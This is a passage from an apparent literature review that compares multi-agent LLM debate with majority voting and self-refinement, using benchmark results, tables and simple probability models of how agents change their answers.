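Choi and colleagues checked the theorem by tracking the five agents' average accuracy from round to round, and they describe the results as essentially flat. This is a fair description of some tests, such as HellaSwag, where Qwen's accuracy went from 79.0% in round 1 to 78.7% in round 5. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The series also starts at round 1, which in the paper's notation is the first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen's agents were right 54.0% of the time in that round, whereas single Qwen answers were right 81.4% of the time. On GSM8K the figures were 77.4% and 87.1%. If the initial answers were as good as these single answers, the first exchange made them much worse on the tests where voting had its lead. The theorem describes a neutral process, so it can explain why debate fails to help, but something else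 must have made debate so harmful in mathematics.

Some of these differences may come from how a program reads the answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When they instead had agents put the final answer in curly brackets, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Misread answers may therefore account for part of debate's early advantage over voting, although this test used a different model from the 2023 study.

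A technical fault can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate transcripts sometimes exceeded the model's context window without warning. When they corrected this, debate went from 1.8 points behind repeated sampling to level with it. Their study covered 23 small open models from 11 developers and more than 5,500 runs. Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on tasks that left room for improvement, but it tied with or lost to a majority vote that generated as much text. They conclude that the gains reported for debate come from sampling several answers.

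### Larger models and DyLAN's personas

Choi and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, while two rounds of debate scored 94.0% and 86.3%. Oddly, a single answer from this larger model scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, below the smaller model's 87.1%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a percentage point of the vote on each of four tests. Debate therefore did about as well as voting with better models.

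They also tried the personas that DyLAN had selected, but without its ranker or early stopping. For GSM8K, the team consisted of a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. For professional medicine, the roles were doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer. The table shows accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | GSM8K | Professional medicine |
|---|---|---|
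| Single answer, average over personas | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Vote over initial answers | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Debate, five rounds | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 89.0 | 83.5 |

On the medical questions, every fully connected or sparse debate beat the vote, though the largest lead was five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate answered 40 fewer questions correctly than the vote, out of 300. The medical result suggests that personas may sometimes give agents something useful to exchange, but the lead is too small to establish this.

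Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tested the same two small models on larger sets of questions. They also used five agents, for five rounds including the initial answers. On the full MMLU, Qwen scored 76.4% with a vote and 72.7% with debate, and Llama scored 71.1% and 68.0%. In both cases, debate did worse than a single answer. Debate did slightly better than voting on formal logic and on the difficult science questions of GPQA, where Llama scored 31.6% with debate and 29.0% with a vote. Across their results, debate tended to help more on harder sets of questions, where the initial answers differed more.

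### Protecting correct answers

If debate is neutral because agents gain and lose correct answers at equal rates, protecting correct answers should make debate useful. Choi and colleagues tested this by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right, while the others could still change theirs. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 82.9%, above the 76.9% from voting.

Locking requires the answer key, so it is only an upper bound, and a loose one because it keeps lucky guesses. An agent that chooses at random between two options and tries again after every wrong choice will soon be right. On HH-RLHF, where the models did no better than guessing, locking raised a sparse team's score from 48.3% to 66.0%.

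Two other rules use the majority answer in place of the answer key. Under one, an agent keeps its response if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the other, an agent adopts the majority response with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 75.2% and 75.8% with these rules, four to five points more than with ordinary debate. But both averages stayed below that of a vote over the initial answers, even in shorter debates. Both rules work largely by keeping the agents close to the result of that vote, which requires no communication.

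### What a bare count leaves out

The simplest objection to the theorem is that a response contains more than an answer. In the count model, a correct proof and a guess have the same effect if they end in the same number. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the model, acknowledge that it reduces belief to counting and ignores both the order in which agents read responses and any rethinking they do on their own.

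Zhu and colleagues then change the model so that each answer counts in proportion to the confidence reported by the agent that gave it. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads three right answers, each with a weight of 1.5, and two wrong ones, each with a weight of 1. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 7.5/11.5, or about 0.65. They prove that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises during debate.

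Language models are often confident when wrong, so the researchers trained their models to report confidence more accurately and to use the confidence their peers reported. On GPQA, which was not part of the training, Llama's score rose to 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for the vote. But a version that started from more varied answers and was trained to combine them without confidence scores reached 35.0%. Most of the gain may therefore come from training the model to use several answers rather than from confidence.

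*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a different term to the counts, a "private critique" for an agent's own assessment of what it has read. If training makes this critique favour the right answer, debate is no longer neutral. Both extensions drop one of the original theorem's assumptions, but the theorem itself remains true.

Experiments also suggest that real agents do more than count votes. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, beliefs end up outside the range of the agents' starting views, which cannot happen if agents only average one another's views. These shifts are not necessarily towards the truth. *When Debate Helps* treats the neutral process as a baseline that real models may or may not follow. It found that correct reasoning swayed agents more than wrong reasoning, even when no answer was stated. Across rounds, Qwen2.5-3B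 barely improved on its initial vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of its own initial vote.

That study also compared debate among four agents with a vote over 20 samples. Debate scored higher on average, 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen3-4B and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Much of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

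### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, using a model in which the content of a response matters. They assume that each answer reflects a "latent concept", an interpretation of the task. In the rolling-circle puzzle, for example, comparing the two circumferences leads to three turns, while following the path of the centre leads to four. Agents read one another's responses as evidence about which interpretation is right.

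Their theorem states that the final result of a debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote over the initial answers. It rests on these assumptions:

- An agent's response depends only on the interpretation it adopts and on its own model.
- The true interpretation gives every agent a better chance of answering correctly than any other does.
- The task itself is more probable under the true interpretation than under any false one.
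- No agent rules out any interpretation from the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one initial response fits the true interpretation better than any false one.

In Choi and colleagues' model, each peer response adds 1 to a count, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model it multiplies the odds of an interpretation by how likely the response is under that interpretation relative to the alternative. Suppose two interpretations start out equally plausible. One response is six times as likely under the true one, and two others are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds of the true interpretation are then 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5 to 1, which is a belief of 0.6, so a single convincing argument can outweigh a majority that points the other way.

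The models also differ in what they assume about the truth. In the count model, the right answer has no advantage except its initial share of belief, whereas Hu and colleagues assume that the task favours the true interpretation and that at least one agent has already given a response supporting it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* therefore treats the two theorems as describing different situations, one neutral and one corrective.

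However, Hu and colleagues' proof takes for granted that one response in favour of the true interpretation makes the group more accurate in the next round. If the two opposing responses in the example were each three times as likely under the false interpretation, the odds in favour of the true one would be 6/9, and belief in it would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The proof's listed assumptions don't exclude this case.

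The proof also assumes that the initial vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent, and that the difference becomes negligible in large teams. For independent agents that are usually right, the difference grows with the size of the team. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the vote is 8 percentage points more accurate than the average agent in a team of five, and 25 points more accurate in a team of 25. The proof therefore leaves out the growing advantage that makes voting hard to beat. At most, it supports the claim that debate can make the average agent more accurate, which is still more than the count model allows.

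Hu and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. Teams of seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which asked them to judge other responses. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat the vote in 15, tied in one and lost in six. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on all six benchmarks, with the largest gain on LLMBar, from 77.8% to 81.8%. On the reasoning questions of BIG-Bench, it lowered Llama3.1-8B's score from 81.8% to 74.0%. On JudgeBench, Hu and colleagues also counted how many of the seven agents were right after each round. By the second round, the counts had clustered at zero and seven.

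## The case for letting one model revise its own answer

Like voting, having a model revise its own answer takes less computation than debate. If it helps as much as debate does, a designer can avoid passing responses between agents.

### Draft, feedback, revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known version of self-refinement. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each task:

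1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes feedback.
3. It reads the question, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback signals that the work is finished, or for at most four iterations.

Let M be the model, x the question, yₜ the draft after t revisions and fₜ the feedback on it. Leaving out the instructions, the procedure is

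fₜ = M(x, yₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ).

Unlike DyLAN's prompts, each revision prompt contains every earlier draft and its feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

In one example, the draft is a Python function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. After feedback that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, the model rewrites the function. Specific feedback of this kind helped most when ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In code optimisation the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

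The table shows GPT-4's scores. For some tasks the score is a percentage of correct or improved outputs, and for others it is how often an evaluator preferred the output.

| Task | First draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
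| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Maths is the exception, and GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT gained no more there than GPT-4 did. For 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it had nothing to revise. When an outside source showed which answers were wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

### When revision made answers worse

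Huang and colleagues tested self-refinement on reasoning questions later in 2023. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, once or twice. The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA:

| Model and test | Initial answer | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
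| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies reported large gains on these tests because they used the answer key to stop revising as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA with the key. This method rewards lucky guesses, as Choi and colleagues' locked answers do.

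The wording of the review prompt explains some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When GPT-4-Turbo was asked only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2 lost accuracy with every wording.

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the gains reported in *Self-Refine*. ChatGPT's drafts had covered 44% of the given concepts, and its revisions 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all the concepts, whereas the feedback step asked which ones were missing. When they made the instruction clear in the first prompt, the drafts covered 81.8%, and self-refinement then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Revision can therefore seem to correct a model's mistakes when it only makes up for an unclear first prompt.

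### Tests on newer models

The models in these studies are long out of date, and many newer ones reason at length before they answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each response against a checklist averaging ten yes-or-no items. Over five turns of self-refinement, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. GPT-5 scored 29.1%.

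But when the prompt listed the checklist items that a response had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the same checklist supplied both the feedback and the grade. It still shows that the model could make the corrections once it knew what to correct, which fits the 2023 finding about maths.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more benefit, especially on problems whose answers are easy to check. In one task, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula was true. Such a choice can be very hard to find but is simple to check. One revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. At most 2.1% of any model's answers went from right to wrong.

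Revision was much less selective on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11.0% of them correctly at first. Revision then made correct answers wrong on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers correct on 11.0%, which raised the score to 13.5%. The model abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers, which is closer to guessing again than to correcting itself, and its score rose only because it had so few correct answers to lose. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over several attempts, so some of the gains they report may come from the extra computation.

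Other apparent gains have nothing to do with reasoning. Scoring programs usually count a response as wrong if they can't find an answer in it. If the first response breaks off early and the second does not, accuracy can rise even if the model's reasoning is no better. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates the effect of changes in readability from that of changes between readable answers in 29 combinations of model and task, mostly with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations with a substantial share of unreadable answers, changes in readability had the larger effect. In five further tests with much larger models, revision changed scores by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net change came from questions on which both answers were readable.

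A model can also create its own outside evidence. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the model writes two programs per round, picks the best so far, and adds what went wrong with the others to a list of things to avoid. It also writes tests, which the system runs on each program. After eight rounds, o4-mini solved 73.9% of hard programming problems, compared with 63.5% for a single attempt. Running the tests accounted for 7.4 points of the gain, and the list and the planning for 3.0. The method also beat RSA, which scored 70.4%, but RSA had little to combine because its population was only two.

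### One line of work or several

In both self-refinement and debate, an agent reconsiders its answer, but self-refinement starts from a single draft. If that draft takes the wrong approach, every revision builds on that approach unless the model abandons it. A debate starts with several separate attempts, so an agent can switch to a peer's approach without having to think of it itself.

A model that reviews its own solution also has to catch errors it accepted when writing it. It does this without the conflicting solutions that warn a debating agent of a possible error when its peers make different mistakes.

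A model working alone has no peer majority to follow, so other agents cannot persuade it to abandon a correct answer. Its prompts are also much shorter. If ten agents each read the responses of the other nine, the program inserts 90 peer responses into prompts every round, whereas an agent working alone reads only its own previous answer.

### Does a lone model get stuck?

Supporters of debate object that a model revising alone tends to stay fixed on its first answer, a problem called degeneration of thought. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues suggest three causes: biases learned in training, resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback. In one example, GPT-3.5 translated a Chinese sentence about destroying an enemy division as "Eat up an enemy division". Self-reflection left this unchanged, while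 debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division".

The wording of the translations also varied more under debate, which scored 49.7 against 19.3 for self-reflection. However, the comparison is tilted towards debate, because the self-reflection score compares a model's first translation with its own revision, while the debate score compares the translations of two debaters, one of whom was told to disagree.

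Other models change their answers too often. GPT-3.5 changed so many answers on CommonsenseQA that its accuracy halved. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Neither these models nor the stubborn ones can reliably tell which answers need changing.

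Separate agents are meant to supply that judgement. *MAR* (2025) modifies Reflexion, in which one model acts, evaluates the result and reflects on it. Because the same model does all three, it tends to reinforce its own misconceptions. In MAR, critics with different reasoning styles debate each failed attempt, and a judge selects or combines their proposals. The paper reports better results than Reflexion, but each failure requires several extra responses.

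*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026) divides the revision of a chatbot's reply among three agents. One checks facts, one checks fit with the user's profile, and one checks coherence. A planner decides which agents to use and in what order. Suppose a user who would not want to be a governor asks when Jonas Galusha first became governor of Vermont, and the chatbot gives the wrong year and asks if the user is interested in the job. A single reviser might correct the year but keep the unsuitable question, which the profile agent should catch.

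The table shows overall quality out of 100, as scored by GPT-4o mini. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Method | User profiles | Factual questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 35.0 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| Self-Refine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| Debate | 34.7 | 61.7 | 54.8 |
| Separate refining agents | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

Self-Refine lowered quality on two of the three sets of conversations, and debate lowered it on all three. The separate agents did best, but their tasks closely match the qualities that GPT-4o mini scored. Each agent also revises the previous agent's version, so the method works on a single answer throughout, as self-refinement does. Its results therefore support dividing up the review more than they support debate.

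### Ten copies, with and without peers

The most direct comparison of peer exchange and solitary revision comes from *The Cost of Consensus*, in which Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of ten copies of one model. All ten answered a question, then revised their answers twice under one of three conditions:

- **Debate.** Each agent read its own answer and the answers of its nine peers, with their reasoning cut to 140 tokens.
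- **Alone.** Each agent read only its own previous answer.
- **Unrelated reasoning.** Each agent read peers' reasoning about other problems. This tests whether any added text has the same effect as relevant text.

In the alone condition, ten copies of the model revise separately, so it does not test one model revising one answer. A vote among the copies decides the output in all three conditions.

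GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger, unusual numbers. MMLU-Hard takes questions from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 problems from GSM-Hard, and every other combination of model and dataset used 100 questions. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Test and model | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Alone (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
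|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

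Agents working alone beat debating agents in all six rows, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents generated about as many tokens in both conditions, but their prompts contained 15,812 tokens in debate and 3,060 when they worked alone.

Llama's accuracy differences are not statistically significant. With Qwen, the alone condition had a small lead over debate on GSM-Hard, of 2.0 to 2.4 points, in all three runs. Its six-point lead on MMLU-Hard depends largely on one run, in which it scored 68% and debate scored 54%. In another run, debate was ahead, 65% to 64%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and the alone condition 60.0%.

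Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard is far too large to be due to chance, and debate scored below even a single answer. In 100 cases, agents working alone succeeded where debate failed, and in 56 of these most of the debating agents had started with the right answer. Agents shown unrelated reasoning also did far worse than agents working alone, so much of the harm seems to come from simply having other text in the prompt.

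A length limit produced a similar collapse on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of Ministral's last-round debate responses were cut off before giving an answer, and debate scored 26.3 points below the alone condition. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the difference fell to 3.3 points. The GSM-Hard tests also used the 350-token limit, but under 1% of their responses were unreadable.

### What changed during the debates

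Bertalanič and Fortuna also tracked individual answers. The recovery rate is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and the loss rate is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Recoverable headroom is the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong. The table gives the figures for the last round of debate, in per cent:

| Test and model | Recovery rate | Loss rate | Agents matching the peer majority | Some agent right | Recoverable headroom |
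|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 10.7 | 70.0 | 26.5 | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 8.0 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 18.9 | 12.9 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 17.7 | 14.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 15.8 | 21.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 24.3 |

Accuracy can fall even when the recovery rate is above the loss rate, if enough agents were right to begin with. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's loss rate was 6.2% when its agents worked alone, almost the same as in debate.

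The study measures conformity by the share of agents that match the peer majority, but this share seems to include agents that already held the majority answer. When Qwen's agents read unrelated reasoning on MMLU-Hard, 25.4% of them matched those peers' most common answer, about what chance would give with four options. Higher agreement among debating agents than among agents working alone is a better sign of conformity. In the last round on MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's agents shared the most common answer in debate, and 81.7% did when working alone. For Llama the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%, but Ministral's agents agreed no more in debate than alone.

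The headroom figures need similar care. Bertalanič and Fortuna present them as evidence that conformity makes teams discard correct answers, but on MMLU-Hard the headroom was larger when agents worked alone: 21.0% for Qwen, 22.7% for Ministral and 41.7% for Llama. Agents working alone give more varied answers, so it is more likely that one of them is correct but loses the vote. That answer may also be correct by luck. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

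### How much the vote contributes

The study also reports the accuracy of the average agent before the vote, which is closer to the case of one model revising its own answer. A separate test gave a single agent ten times the usual output allowance, with instructions to work carefully and check its answer. The table shows accuracy (%):

| Test and model | Average agent, debate | Average agent, alone | Single agent, longer answer |
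|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 14.4 | 37.3 | 18.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 59.9 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 59.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 43.8 | 42.4 | 46.7 |

In three of the six rows (Qwen on GSM-Hard and Llama on both tests), the average agent was more accurate after debate than after working alone, but the team's vote was less accurate. Working alone led in these rows because voting helped more, not because individual agents revised better. On GSM-Hard, voting raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.0 points when the agents had worked alone, but by only 2.7 points after debate. The smaller gain reflects the loss of independence described in the previous section.

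The single agent with the longer allowance beat the average agent working alone in four of the six rows. It also beat the full debate in four, using a small fraction of the tokens. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen used 619 tokens per question as a single agent and 17,401 in debate. But on GSM-Hard, its longer answer was 15 points less accurate than the debate. The single agents stopped well before the limit, and their prompt differed from the usual one, so the test does not isolate the effect of length. Later comparisons give both methods equal thinking budgets.

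Another problem is that the first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning, and the revision prompt did not repeat that limit. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten agents was right on 39.7% of the problems in the first round. After each agent had revised its own answer twice, the share rose to 70.3%, so the agents solved many problems that none of them had solved at first. Some of this gain may come from real correction and some from having more room to reason, much as Self-Refine's gain with concepts came from a better instruction.

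### Larger models, fewer peers and mixed teams

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran several smaller tests to see how far the result extends. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, agents working alone scored 63.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.6% for debate. When each 7B agent read two peers instead of nine, debate used less than half as much computation and its accuracy barely changed.

Debate scored higher in two tests. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 87.0% alone, although on GSM-Hard it scored slightly lower with debate, at 72.0% compared with 73.6%. A mixed team of five Llama and five Ministral agents solved 62.0% of GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% without it, the clearest advantage for debate in the study. The same team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 48.0% compared with 54.5%.

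A mixed team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 35.0% on GSM-Hard when the agents worked alone, lower than both the all-Qwen team and the all-Llama team. This is hard to explain, since the agents didn't read each other's answers in that condition, and is a reason to be cautious about the results for mixed teams.

The main experiments used only small models, teams of ten and one revision prompt, without roles or a judge. The cut to 140 tokens may also have removed the step that would have shown whether a peer was right. The study is therefore strong evidence against this common form of debate among copies of a small model, but weaker evidence against exchange in general.

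### Revising several attempts separately

The alone condition amounts to a method of its own: make several attempts, revise each without showing it to the others, and vote at the end. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, developed a version with eight attempts. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites an attempt, criticises it and corrects it. The table shows accuracy (%) on 500 MATH problems:

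| Model | Vote over eight attempts | Vote after separate revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 58.0 |

The smallest model's score nearly doubled, but criticism contributed little to the gain, since the model still reached 55.6% without that step. Most of the gain came from rewriting the attempts, and given Chen, Qu and Wang's results, some of it may come from making answers readable. The full method makes 104 model calls per question, compared with eight for the plain vote, and Bilal and colleagues did not test a vote that used the same amount of computation.

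## Whether agents respond to reasons or to agreement

When an agent reads its peers' responses, it sees both their arguments and how many of them agree. The case for debate depends on agents responding to the arguments. If they can tell sound reasoning from unsound, a single agent with the correct solution can persuade the whole team. If they mostly adopt the majority answer, the exchange only spreads an answer that was already common, and a vote would have picked it with less computation.

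### When an exchange raises accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple rule for what one round does to the average agent. Let p be the share of agents that are right before the round, R the recovery rate and L the loss rate. Wrong agents make up 1 − p of the team, and a share R of them become right. Right agents make up p of the team, and a share L of them become wrong. Expected accuracy therefore changes by

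(1 − p)R − pL,

which is positive only if p is below the threshold

p* = R/(R + L).

Suppose the recovery rate R is 20% and the loss rate L is 10%, so the threshold p* is two thirds. If 50 of 100 agents are right, 10 of the others recover and 5 right ones go wrong, so 55 end up right. If 80 are right, only 4 recover and 8 go wrong, leaving 76. The same rates therefore raise accuracy when a team starts below the threshold and lower it when the team starts above. If the rates stay the same in later rounds, the distance between accuracy p and p* shrinks by a factor of 1 − R − L each round, so accuracy settles at the threshold wherever it started.

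The rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna published in *The Cost of Consensus* give very different thresholds for different models and tests. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, the threshold is 18.9/(18.9 + 12.9), or about 0.59. For Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, it is 10.7/(10.7 + 70.0), or about 0.13, so debate would help only if fewer than about one agent in seven were right. The table compares all six thresholds with the accuracy of a single answer and of the average agent after two exchanges (%):

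| Test and model | Threshold | One answer | Average agent after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73 | 25.6 | 56.1 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 13 | 24.7 | 14.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 42 | 19.7 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 59 | 57.3 | 59.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 54 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 42 | 46.0 | 43.8 |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction in all six cases. This is a weak test of the rule, because the rates come from the same debates as the accuracy changes. If R and L describe a single round, accuracy must have risen in that round whenever p was below the threshold.

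The rule also assumes that both rates are constant and, in particular, don't depend on how many peers are right. Qwen's results on GSM-Hard show that real rates can change. Applying the last round's rates twice to the initial 25.6% gives 47%, but the agents reached 56%. They must have gained more in the first exchange than in the second, perhaps because the revision prompt dropped the limit on the length of their reasoning.

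Finally, the rule describes the average agent, but the output usually comes from a vote, which can become less accurate even when the average agent improves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models agents that each either keep their answer or copy a randomly chosen peer. The average agent's expected accuracy never changes, but the answers become more alike. If agents copy half the time, a team of five is equivalent to about 3.0 independent agents after one round and 1.8 after three. In an experiment with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

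### Counting peers or weighing their arguments

To tell whether agents respond to reasons, the recovery and loss rates have to depend on what the peers answered. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out two ways in which they might. Let x be the share of an agent's peers that are right. In the linear version, a wrong agent recovers with probability ax and a right agent goes wrong with probability b(1 − x). The constant a measures the pull of right answers, and b the pull of wrong ones. In a large team x is close to p, so accuracy changes by

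(1 − p)ap − pb(1 − p) = (a − b)p(1 − p).

Agents that only count their peers' answers are pulled equally by right and wrong ones, so a equals b and the expected change is zero. Choi and colleagues proved the same result for their count model. If right answers come with more convincing arguments, a is larger than b and accuracy rises from any starting point.

In the other version, agents respond disproportionately to large majorities, with switching probabilities of ax² and b(1 − x)². Accuracy now changes even if a equals b. With both constants at 0.4, a team that is 70% right rises to 73.4%, and one that is 30% right falls to 26.6%. This kind of majority pressure, like a vote, helps on questions that most agents get right and hurts on the rest.

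These models make the disagreement testable. Evidence that agents follow their peers shows only that a and b are above zero. The case for debate depends on a being larger than b, and testing that requires comparing the pull of right answers with the pull of wrong ones.

### Right answers that turned wrong

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, using 100 questions from each and five repetitions. The agents were built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some teams had three copies of one model and others were mixed. After giving initial answers, the agents debated for two rounds using Du and colleagues' prompt, which presents peers' reasoning as additional advice.

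In 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, a vote after the debate was less accurate than a vote before it. All ten teams lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA (by 0.8 to 8.0 points), seven did on MMLU, and four did on GSM8K. The standard errors are mostly between 1 and 4 points, so many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, but some are large. On MMLU, two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, although the stronger model had the majority, and three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, which is about what guessing would give. A team with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K.

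Wynn and colleagues then found that more individual answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to switch to a wrong one when neither peer agreed with it, and least likely when both did. They take this as strong preliminary evidence that social influence affects the agents' reasoning.

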